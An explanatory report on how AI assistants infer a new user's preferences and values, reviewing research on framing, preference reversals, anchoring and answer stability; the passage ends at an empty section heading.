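# Inferring a New User's Values When Preferences Are Constructed During Elicitation

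## The problem of asking a new user what they want

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers or values by asking them or by giving them choices to make. Economists, market researchers and doctors did this long before AI assistants existed. Assistants now do it too, often with people they have no record of, because a good reply for one person can be a bad one for another. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of two people who ask an assistant how best to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and evidence-based protocols, and the other is a patient with no medical background who wants plain steps to follow. Neither will volunteer this, so the assistant has to ask.

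Suppose a new user asks about back pain, and the assistant asks whether they would like a thorough explanation. They say yes, so the assistant records that they like thorough explanations and gives them long replies from then on. But the user might also have said yes to a short explanation if the assistant had offered one. Perhaps they had never thought about how long an explanation of back pain should be, and agreeing was the quickest way to get to the answer. In that case, part of what the assistant recorded came from its own question.

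Researchers call it a cold start when an assistant must adapt to a user about whom it has no relevant history. As Bose and colleagues point out, even someone with years of past conversations is a cold start again whenever a new task depends on preferences those conversations never touched. The assistant builds a profile, its stored estimate of what the user prefers, including preferences it has inferred without asking. It can build the profile from explicit answers, such as ratings, or from implicit evidence, such as what the user looks at or buys. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, treat these as two ends of a continuum, with many methods in between.

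### Preferences and values

A preference ranks particular options, as when a user would rather have one reply than another. A value is broader and guides many choices, including ones the person has not yet faced. Ordering lentils tonight shows a preference for lentils over the other dishes on the menu. Vegetarianism is more like a value, because it tends to persist when circumstances change. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) notes that learning that meat is on sale would not normally change what a vegetarian eats.

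Systems infer values from preferences mainly because they can record choices but not values, and people have trouble stating their values in a form a system can use. Someone may know they want more vacation and still, as Pommeranz and colleagues observe, find it unnatural to say that they like 30 days 2.5 times as much as 28. A system also can't ask about every future choice in advance. In Bose and colleagues' experiments, replies to each task can vary along 15 dimensions, such as level of detail, tone and use of analogies. The system may ask about five, and a typical user cares about two to four. The system infers the user's other preferences from patterns across other users. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so a single yes to "thorough" changes its estimates of several preferences it didn't ask about.

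It is easy to take this too far. OpenAI's help pages give two small examples. *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes a user who once said they liked Thai food, which ChatGPT may take into account when they later ask what to have for lunch. *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* describes a user who has said they dislike clowns and is searching for a goofy dog costume. ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes, though OpenAI concedes that the user might have been open to one.

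Most research on elicitation is about minor preferences, such as those over products, gambles and styles of reply. Preferences about lunch or dog costumes are very different from a person's views on honesty or on what they owe their parents, so each result needs a further argument before it can be applied to someone's values.

### The standard model of choice

Much of the work on learning from choices rests on one simple model. Each option has a fixed number for each user, its utility, which measures how much that user likes it. The user usually picks the option with the higher utility but sometimes slips, and slips are rarer when the gap is wide. In the most common version, the probability of choosing A over B is

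P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

where u_A and u_B are the two utilities. This is the logistic model. Statisticians also know it as the Bradley–Terry model, usually written with strengths in place of utilities: if s = e^u, the probability is s_A / (s_A + s_B).

Suppose a thorough explanation has a utility of 1.5 for some user and a short one has a utility of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the user picks the thorough one. A difference of 3 would raise the chance to 95%, and a difference of zero would make it 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both utilities doesn't change the probabilities. To learn about the user's utilities, a system solves the formula for the difference. If the user picks the thorough option 73 times in 100, the system infers a difference of about 1.

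Bose and colleagues use a similar model in which users answer on a scale. Each answer equals what the user's underlying tastes would predict, plus noise that averages zero. The formula differs, but the assumptions are much the same.

Bose and colleagues model a user's preferences as a hidden state that questions partly uncover, which assumes that the preferences exist before anyone asks. Each preference dimension has a setting for indifference, but none for a user who hasn't made up their mind. The experiments make the same assumption, because their simulated users answer from a preset list of preferences. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences, and that their method does not help people form preferences they haven't yet considered.

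Even a person with firm views may not have a single fixed utility for each option. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone who belongs both to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whiskey club. This person favors smoky whiskies as a club member but has no ranking of whiskies as a member of the other group. Leibo and colleagues argue that no single utility scale covers both roles, and that people let one role guide them in some settings and the other elsewhere.

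The model also assumes that equivalent ways of asking about someone's preferences produce the same ranking, which decision researchers call procedure invariance. Leibo and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is choosing between foods. You could offer her pairs, such as apple or banana, then banana or chocolate, and note each choice. Or you could ask her to rank the whole list. If Alice were fully rational, the two methods would produce the same ranking. They say this is very unlikely in practice, in part because people favor items at the beginning and end of a list.

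Finally, the model assumes that error is random. It allows for plenty of mistakes, so long as they don't lean consistently one way.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

All three assumptions are harder to defend if people work out what they prefer while they are answering. Pommeranz and colleagues contrast two views of the person being asked. In economic theory, the rational consumer has stable, consistent preferences and knows what they are. In the other view, which a good deal of decision research supports, people form a preference when they are asked about it, and the result is usually called a constructed preference. On one account in their review, people build it from whatever memories the question brings to mind, such as earlier choices, past episodes and general attitudes, and their mood affects which of these come first. So a preference can be built entirely from the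 user's own memories and attitudes while the question influences which ones get used.

When users construct their preferences during elicitation, the form of a question can influence their answers. A frame is any feature of a question's presentation that doesn't change the options themselves, such as its wording, the order of the options, which one is the default, or whether an outcome is described as a loss or a gain. An artifact is the part of a recorded preference that is due to the frame or the elicitation method and would disappear under an equivalent one. The extreme case is a preference reversal, in which the same person ranks A above B under one method and B above A under another.

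An artifact does a kind of damage that random error doesn't, and some invented numbers show why. Take a user who slightly prefers short explanations, so that "short" beats "thorough" by 0.4 in utility. Suppose too that people lean toward agreeing with whatever an assistant offers, and that this leaning adds 1.2 to the utility of whichever option the question names. The logistic formula then gives:

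| Question | Utility of thorough minus short | Share of answers favoring thorough |
|---|---|---|
| "Short or thorough?" | −0.4 | 40% |
| "Would you like a thorough explanation?" | +0.8 | 69% |
| "Would you like a short explanation?" | −1.6 | 17% |

With the neutral question, one answer is weak evidence of this user's taste, since they pick "thorough" four times in ten. After 100 answers, the observed share will be around 40%, give or take 5 points. After 10,000, it will be within about half a point, and the slips will have canceled out, so the system will have recovered the mild taste for brevity. Nobody would put up with 10,000 questions about explanation length, and a person who remembers their last answer isn't giving a fresh one, so it is easier to picture 10,000 users with identical tastes.

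Now suppose the assistant asks only whether the user would like a thorough explanation. The share of yes answers settles at 69%, and the system infers a difference of +0.8. This estimate has the wrong sign, and more answers make it more precise but no more accurate. A system that asked the same user only about short explanations would get a yes 83% of the time and conclude that the user strongly prefers short ones. Both systems would be confident in their conflicting conclusions.

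The system can't detect this problem by studying its data more closely, because a user who truly favors thorough explanations by 0.8 and feels no push to agree would give the same pattern of answers as the user in the example. The formula includes only the sum of taste and push, so answers to a single wording can't separate the two. Adding a second wording that pushes the other way helps, since the average of +0.8 and −1.6 is −0.4, the right answer. But this works only because the push in the example is equally strong in both directions, which a real system would have to assume or find out.

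Some users pose a harder problem because they have an unformed preference, meaning no settled view until somebody asks. The example assumed a true figure of −0.4 for the system to find. If there is no true figure, the neutral wording still produces a number, but it is unclear what that number estimates.

### How assistants in 2026 learn about new users

The large AI companies give users several ways to say what they want, and their assistants also pick up a good deal unprompted.

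The most direct way to ask new users what they want is a settings menu. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, users can choose More, Default or Less for warmth, enthusiasm, lists and emojis in replies. The menu starts on Default, which itself frames the choice. A user who leaves it there may like the standard tone or may never have opened the menu, and the stored setting is the same either way. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes comparable controls for Claude, including written instructions that apply to every conversation and styles such as concise and explanatory. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends using ChatGPT's equivalent, custom instructions, for "stable preferences" about things like tone and format. That is sensible advice for people who have such preferences, but new users may not have them yet.

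Assistants also ask opening questions. The shopping tool described in OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) asked about budget, who the item was for and which features mattered, then let users mark products "More like this" or "Not interested". Anthropic's *Explore what Claude can do for you* invites newcomers to state their role and get a guide suited to it. But in a 2026 benchmark that Bose and colleagues build on, 29% of leading models' attempts to elicit preferences produced replies that fit the user worse than a generic reply would have.

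Much of the profile now comes from memory, which requires no questions. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process that combines many past conversations into an updated picture of the user, including "implicit preferences" that the user never stated as preferences. Claude saves topics during a chat without waiting for the user to say "remember this", and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists communication preferences and working style among the things it keeps. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans. In early 2026 Google was letting paying adult subscribers in the United States connect Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube history to Gemini, so a new Gemini user might arrive with years of data. It is unclear how much of that data bears on how they like back pain explained.

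Users have a limited ability to correct these profiles. Anthropic lets them read, edit or delete each topic Claude has saved. ChatGPT shows a summary, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* cautions that the summary may omit details, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped the reply. Users also need to know their own preferences to spot a mistake, and someone who had no view about long explanations before the assistant asked has no earlier preference to compare the entry with.

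By default, Anthropic keeps religious beliefs, politics and health out of Claude's memory, for good privacy reasons. As a result, an ordinary Claude profile may hold a lot about how a person likes a memo laid out but little about the convictions they would name if asked what they value.

How much do the method, wording and order of questions change people's answers, and would the same people answer the same way a month later? When two answers conflict, what should a system infer about the person who gave them? A system that picks its questions to learn as quickly as possible may be quickly learning artifacts of those questions. An early artifact might last, either in the profile or in the user, who could come to like long explanations after getting enough of them. Could an assistant help someone form a view without supplying one? And which ways of asking about, inferring and storing preferences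 would keep the back-pain user's yes from counting for more than it should?

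## How the method, wording and order of questions change the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people often rank two options differently when they choose between them than when they put a price on each. If their preferences were fixed, the two rankings should match. The experiments used pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair, the safe bet, gave a high chance of a modest win. The other, the long shot, gave a lower chance of a much bigger win. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Either bet would earn about $3.95 per play on average.

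In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket to each bet, one at a time, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Their choices split almost evenly between safe bets and long shots. But when students had chosen the safe bet, they later priced the long shot higher 83% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

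In the second experiment, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. In the third, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. The percentages below are shares of the choices people made for that bet.

| Experiment | Pricing question | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
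|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real bets | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals. Suppose a fraction p of the answers come from people who truly prefer the safe bet under both methods, and that people sometimes slip, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. You can then calculate p(1 − p) from the four combinations of choice and price in the data. For the first experiment it comes to 0.295, but p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no value of p fits. Since 0.295 is not far above 0.25, they also checked the case where p is exactly one half. Slips should then produce the two kinds of reversal equally often, but in the first experiment 42.5% of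 all answers were reversals toward the long shot and 3.1% were toward the safe bet.

Indifference doesn't explain these contradictions either. The students in the first experiment rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The average rating was 2.94, and it was just as high for choices they later contradicted. An assistant that asked users how sure they were would probably miss these cases.

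After the third experiment, the experimenter tried to talk 11 of the 14 students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how a trader could use them as a "money pump". Suppose a student prices the long shot at 900 points and the safe bet at 400, but would rather play the safe bet. The trader sells them the long shot for 900, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for 400. The student is now 500 points poorer and owns neither bet, and the trader can start again. The other two students refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. Researchers still dispute whether there is a true preference behind such answers. One student explained that his view of the long shot had changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something."

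### Economists try to remove the effect

The finding conflicted with economists' theories of choice, which generally assume that a person has one ranking of the options. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." They listed ways the laboratory setting might have produced the result, such as that the students might have had no reason to think hard, misunderstood the pricing task, or behaved oddly around psychologists.

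Experimenters in this field use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964 to give people a reason to name honest prices. The seller of a bet names a price, and then a random device produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the named price, the seller sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise the seller keeps the bet and plays it. Sellers do best to name exactly what the bet is worth to them, because with a higher price they can lose a sale they would have welcomed, and with a lower one they can end up selling for less than the bet is worth to them.

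Grether and Plott set out to make the reversals disappear, but the reversals persisted even with real stakes. People who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time when they received a flat fee for taking part, and 70% of the time when the stakes were real. The increase is weaker evidence than the persistence, because this measure counts only people who chose the safe bet and can change when the mix of tastes in the group changes.

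### Why prices and choices disagree

A reversal can occur either because a person's preferences are circular or because the prices they give don't match preferences that are otherwise orderly. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these two causes by adding a sure sum of money.

Suppose someone chooses a safe bet over a long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. They are then offered a choice between each bet and a sure $5. If they follow their prices, they will take the long shot over the $5 and the $5 over the safe bet. Since they also chose the safe bet over the long shot, their choices are circular even without considering the prices. If they instead take the $5 over the long shot, they overpriced the long shot, and if they take the safe bet over the $5, they underpriced the safe bet.

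Only about 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. In nearly two thirds, people overpriced the long shot and made no comparable mistake with the safe bet. Most reversals were therefore failures of procedure invariance, because pricing the bets produced a different order from choosing between them. This also counted against theories that explained reversals as circular preferences.

Tversky and colleagues favored scale compatibility as the explanation, meaning that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as their answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize counts for more when people price a bet than when they choose between bets. If this is right, reversals should also occur without risk, and they found some. When offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, most people chose the smaller, earlier payment, but when asked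 what each was worth today, most put a higher price on the larger, later one. Over several such pairs, people chose the earlier payment 74% of the time and priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment partly fits the compatibility explanation. Across its 49 pairs of bets, the larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55). The relative size of the prizes was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). But possible losses affected choices and not prices, which compatibility alone wouldn't predict, since losses are in dollars too. Lichtenstein and Slovic's own account explains this better. They thought that people pricing an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downward for everything else, usually by too little. There is no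 such starting point when people choose between two bets.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that a change in weights didn't fit their data, and proposed instead that the method of asking changes how people combine the information. When people rated how attractive a gamble was, they seemed under some conditions to add its probability and its payoff, whereas when they priced it, they seemed to multiply them. This could reverse the order of two gambles without any change in how much people like money or fear risk. In an invented example, the safe bet scores 0.95 for probability and 0.25 for payoff, and the long shot scores 0.4 and 0.7. Adding gives 1.2 for the safe bet and 1.1 for the long shot, while multiplying gives about 0.24 and 0.28.

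If pricing only inflates the weight people put on money, a system could try to estimate the inflation and remove it. That correction won't work if people are using another rule altogether, because there is no single weight to adjust.

### A life-saving program, chosen and matched

Unlike bets, many decisions have one attribute that is obviously the most important. When people choose between options, they tend to pick the one that is better on that attribute. They give it less weight in matching, where they adjust one option until it seems as good as the other. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, named this the prominence effect and explained it with a contingent weighting model, in which the rate at which people trade one attribute for another depends on how they are asked.

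One of their problems concerned road deaths in Israel, which then stood at about 600 a year. People read about two safety programs:

| Program | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

Program X costs $43 million more than Program Y and prevents 70 more deaths, so each additional death prevented costs about $614,000. Anyone who picks X is acting as if preventing a death is worth at least that much. When people chose between the programs, 67% picked X.

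Other people saw the same problem with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two programs equally attractive. Suppose the cost of X was missing and someone wrote $40 million. That person would be willing to spend $28 million more than Y costs to prevent 70 more deaths, or $400,000 per death. X actually costs $55 million, so they should prefer Y. They would have needed to write $55 million or more to agree with the people who chose X. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for X.

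A formula much simpler than the contingent weighting model is enough to show the conflict. Let w be the value of preventing one death, in millions of dollars, so that a program's overall value is

V = w × (deaths prevented) − cost

Option X prevents 70 more deaths than option Y and costs $43 million more, so X is better only if preventing a death is worth more than about $614,000. Two thirds of people made choices that implied a value above that figure, but 96% gave matching answers that implied a value below it. A planner who wanted to know what the public would pay to prevent a death could get a figure on either side of $614,000, depending on the method they picked.

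The prominence effect is a natural explanation, since saving lives is easy to defend as a reason for choosing X, while matching makes people work out an exchange rate between lives and money. But people who fill in a cost are also answering in dollars, so scale compatibility would shift answers in the same direction. We can't tell from this problem alone how much each contributes.

This example is closer to values than the bets are. Most people would say that lives matter more than money, and the choices fit that statement better than the matching answers do. The same thing could happen when an assistant asks about privacy. A user who has to choose between a private service and a cheaper one may pick the private one. But if asked how much extra they would pay each month for privacy, the same user may name a figure lower than the price difference. The entry in the user's profile would then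 depend on which question the assistant asked, and either entry would look like a fact about how much the user values privacy.

### One at a time or side by side

Other researchers later directly studied what the student had noticed in saying that the long shot looked different on its own. Hsee, Loewenstein, Blount and Bazerman compared joint evaluation, where people see the options together, with separate evaluation, where each person sees only one. *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes one of the examples. One political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, while a rival would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. When each person judged only one candidate, people thought better of the first. People who saw both preferred the second and said the extra jobs more than made up for the conviction.

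The explanation is that some attributes are easier to judge by themselves than others. Everyone knows that a drunk-driving conviction is bad, but few people know whether 1,000 is a lot of jobs for a district, so that number has little effect on their judgment until they can compare it with another. This is a reversal between groups, because different people judged the candidates separately, and it doesn't show that any one person held both rankings.

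Assistants use separate evaluation when a user gives a single reply a thumbs up or down, and joint evaluation when the user picks the better of two replies. Tone is easy to judge from one reply, but it is much harder to tell whether an explanation of back pain left out something important without a fuller one to compare it with. A system may therefore learn more about tone from thumbs ratings and more about completeness from side-by-side choices. Side-by-side choices could also overstate a difference that the user would never notice in ordinary use, when they see only one reply.

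*Agents to the Rescue?* (West, Ariely and colleagues, 1999) considers how a designer should choose among elicitation methods. West and colleagues imagined a benefactor who gives you a laptop but lets a machine select the model. The machine could use your past purchases, your choices among hypothetical laptops, your ratings of whole laptops, or your ratings of each feature's importance. They thought that choice-based methods suit people who know the product well, and recommended ratings for newcomers, who can learn about the features while rating them. This advice is sensible, but a newcomer's ratings may not match their later choices.

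### The reasons that come to mind first

Query theory explains these effects through memory. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed it to account for the endowment effect, in which people ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. On their account, a person naming a price silently asks themselves a series of questions, such as "What are the reasons for having this?" and "What are the reasons for not having it?" People think of more reasons for whichever question they ask first, and those reasons make it harder to remember reasons for the other side. Sellers tend to start with the reasons for having the thing, and buyers with the reasons against.

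To test this, researchers have people list their thoughts as they decide, and then score the order. If there are n thoughts, I is the median position of those that raise the value, and D is the median position of those that lower it, then

score = 2(D − I) / n

Someone who lists two thoughts in favor and then two against has I = 1.5 and D = 3.5, which gives a score of 1. The opposite order gives −1. In the endowment studies, sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so both tended to start with thoughts in favor, though buyers did so less strongly. It is therefore too simple to say that buyers and sellers list their thoughts in opposite orders.

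Changing only the order of people's thoughts provides better evidence. When the researchers had people start with the question they would normally consider second, for example by asking sellers to think first about the drawbacks, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments had a similar gap between buying and selling prices. Selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while buying prices averaged a few cents below it. The comparison isn't exact because the two experiments used different bets. But the lower buying prices made long shots less likely to be overpriced, and there were fewer reversals in the predicted direction.

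The order in which an assistant asks its own questions may affect a user's answer. If it asks what the user would like about a detailed explanation before asking what would annoy them about one, query theory predicts a more favorable answer than if it asked in the opposite order. This influence is hard to see because each question is reasonable, a transcript would show that the user had considered both sides, and the considerations in the answer would all be the user's own.

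### Wording, layout and earlier choices

Wording can change answers even when the method and the facts stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* discusses a problem about two treatments for lung cancer. One group read the results as survival. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all live through treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five years. Another group read the same results as mortality. For example, of 100 people who have surgery, 10 die during the operation or recovery and 32 have died by the end of the first year.

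In the survival version, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the mortality version. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this is because radiation's main advantage, avoiding the immediate risk, looks bigger when described as cutting deaths from 10% to zero than as raising survival from 90% to 100%. People can convert one version into the other by subtracting from 100, but they evidently don't do so unprompted.

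This problem and the road-safety problem suggest that framing can affect people's answers even on serious subjects. Both set two things that people care about against each other, in a combination that few people have thought through. Conversations about values often involve such conflicts. A vegetarian who is offered meat, by contrast, already has an answer. None of the studies here tested settled convictions like vegetarianism, so they leave open how much wording would affect those.

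The page around a question can also affect the answer. West and colleagues describe an experiment in which one brief exposure to a shopping site's background wallpaper made particular product attributes seem more important and changed what people chose. They also describe online wine stores where shoppers paid most attention to price when prices were easy to take in and quality was not. When information about quality was easy to find, shoppers cared less about price and later reported being happier with the wines they had bought. So one layout may serve people better than another, even though both influence them.

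Earlier questions are part of the setting too. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, had students choose among products, including laptops, in two sessions about five minutes apart. In the first session, some students chose between a laptop with a slower processor and 2 GB of memory and one with a faster processor and 1 GB. Others also saw a decoy laptop with the slower processor and 1.7 GB. Nobody should want the decoy, since the first laptop is as fast and has more memory. But decoys like this tend to make the option that beats them more popular, which marketing researchers call the attraction effect.

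In the second session, everyone saw the original two laptops plus a compromise with middling speed and memory. Across all six products, 31% of students who had seen decoys picked the compromise, compared with 47% of those who had chosen without decoys and 49% of those who had made no earlier choices. Shen and Liu also looked only at students who had first chosen the option the decoy favored. Among them, 28% of those who had seen the decoy picked the compromise, compared with 40% of those who had not. This comparison is less secure because it sorts students by what they chose as well as by the group they were randomly assigned to.

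Shen and Liu think the decoy led students to weigh speed against memory and so learn which mattered more to them. If so, what the students learned depended on which decoy the experimenters had added. They might have reached a different conclusion if the decoy had been worse than the other laptop instead.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary starting point

An anchor is a number that people see before giving their own and that pulls their answer toward it. In 2003, Ariely and colleagues used anchors to show how a person could give orderly answers without already having orderly preferences.

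At the first meeting of a business school class, 55 students saw six products, including computer accessories, wine, chocolates and a book. The students wrote down whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they wrote down the most they would pay. A random device determined whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum would count, and a student could end up actually buying one product. The table compares the 20% of students with the lowest numbers to the 20% with the highest.

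| Product | Average maximum price, lowest numbers | Average maximum price, highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as those with low numbers. A social security number carries no information about a wine's quality or going price, so the students could not have been using it as a hint. Yet their answers made sense relative to one another. More than 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball, and a similar share valued the rare wine above the ordinary one. In both groups, the rare wine was worth about 1.35 times as much as the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of arbitrary prices and consistent relative values "coherent arbitrariness".

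They explain it by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. For example, a shopper might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Her number ends in 25, so she is asked whether she would pay $25. That price is inside both ranges, so her preferences don't settle the answer, but she has to give one, and she says yes to the average wine. Her later answers have to fit that one, so the rare wine must be worth more than $25, because it is better. When she later names her maximum prices, both will be above $25 and the rare wine's will be higher.

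Suppose a second shopper has the same ranges, but her number ends in 12 and she happens to say no to the average wine at $12. She will price it below $12. You could ask both shoppers twenty more questions about wine and find no contradiction in either one's answers, even though they started with the same tastes and ended up more than $13 apart on the same bottle.

This undermines the common practice of treating consistent answers as evidence of real, stable preferences. People remember what they said and try to be consistent with it, so a user's later answers may fit the first one because they came from it. Ariely and colleagues cite an even simpler case from the economist Gary Becker, who pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who bought at random within their budgets would still, as a group, buy less of a good when its price went up. Checking answers for consistency is therefore much better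 at detecting problems than at ruling them out.

An assistant could produce the same pattern without using numbers. It asks a new user whether they want a thorough explanation, and they say yes. It then asks whether they also want examples and sources and, having just said they want thoroughness, they say yes again. The assistant now has three consistent answers, but the last two may add no information beyond the first.

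In the wine study, the anchor changed how much students would pay but not which wine they preferred. A system that only needs to know which of two options a user likes better might therefore avoid this problem. It would be safest where one option is plainly better on the features that matter, as with the two wines. Neither bet was plainly better, and which one people ranked higher depended on the method.

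### Experience, money and familiar goods

Many economists suspect that effects like these are artifacts of laboratory experiments and fade when people have experience, real stakes or familiar options. The evidence is mixed and varies by effect.

The reversals between choice and price persisted with real stakes in Lichtenstein and Slovic's roulette experiment and in Grether and Plott's experiment. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas, who were used to gambling and did it by choice. Like the students, the patrons used different strategies for choosing bets and for pricing them, and reversed their preferences as a result. They did so both with bets that would lose money on average and with bets that would make money.

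Expertise didn't help with the cancer problem either. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the effect of the wording was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

Repeated practice with feedback looks more promising. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied people's choices and prices under different incentives and in markets, with repetition and feedback. Collins and James (2015) credit Grether and Cox with making reversals less frequent, which Grether and Plott's changes had not done. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals go in both directions about equally, roughly as random errors would, and a system can average out random errors.

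The evidence for price anchoring is less consistent. Ariely and colleagues found that the effect persisted with practice. In one experiment, 132 people at MIT heard an unpleasant 30-second tone and said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again for various lengths of time. Some had first considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents and others 50 cents. Over nine rounds, in which they often heard the sound again, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group asked for 60. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with simple lotteries.

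Maniadis, Tufano and List reported failing to replicate one of the original results. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. Other researchers have since found anchoring effects on prices, but smaller than the original ones. Anchoring on factual questions has replicated much more reliably. When researchers repeated the classic experiments in 36 samples, the effects were stronger than in the original study. So anchors probably affect some prices, but it is doubtful that a random number usually triples them.

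The explanation for anchoring is in doubt as well. If people start at the anchor and adjust too little, giving them more time should let them adjust further. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four studies with 898 participants in which more time had no such effect. Anchoring disappeared in two of the studies, where people answered on a visual scale or picked one of two alternatives. That should make a designer cautious about assuming that an anchoring effect will be the same size for a different kind of question. The studies also raise a problem for Lichtenstein and Slovic's account of why people overprice long shots, which relies on the same idea of adjusting too little. The preference reversals occur whether or not that account is right.

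Few of the conditions that reduce these effects are present when someone first uses an assistant. In the market experiments, people made similar decisions repeatedly and saw how each one turned out. A new user may answer a setup question once and never see what the assistant would have done with the other answer. People are also more familiar with some choices than others. Someone who has bought coffee every morning for ten years has had plenty of practice deciding how they like it, but may never have had to say how much detail they want in an explanation of back pain, or how bluntly they want an assistant to tell them they are wrong.

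## How stable people's answers are when they are asked again

An assistant that asks a question only once can't tell whether the user would have answered the same way a week later. To find out, psychologists ask again and measure how well the two sets of answers agree, which they call test-retest reliability. Researchers who collect moral preferences for AI systems have mostly skipped this step, as Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*.

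They tested it themselves by asking people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. People judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs were new, but six appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognize. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analyzed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least 300 questions.

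In one of the controversial pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The first patient got 53% of all the answers. In the uncontroversial pairs, one patient was better on nearly everything and got over 99% of the answers.

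For each pair of patients, Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that favored the patient they chose more often. In the second study, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the uncontroversial pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the controversial ones. The first study used simpler cases, and stability on the pairs meant to be controversial was higher, at 90% to 95%.

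These percentages overstate how steady people are. The second study showed each pair up to 20 times, and someone who flipped a coin every time would score about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. A person who picks their usual patient 86% of the time will give two different answers 24% of the time when asked twice. The averages also hide large differences between people. On the controversial pairs, some people switched about half the time and others never did. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

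A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It analyzed answers from 404 people who had completed three to five sessions of kidney cases, with eight facts about each patient. On average, people's answers differed from their usual answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the case involved more tradeoffs.

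Choosing who gets a kidney draws more on a person's values than choosing a laptop or a reply style does, but the participants were laypeople and no real patient depended on their answers. The most stable answers reveal the least about any one person. Almost anyone would give the kidney to a patient who is better on nearly everything, whatever weight they put on dependents or waiting time. A system has to ask about harder tradeoffs to learn how people's values differ, and answers to those questions are less stable.

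### Why close cases change

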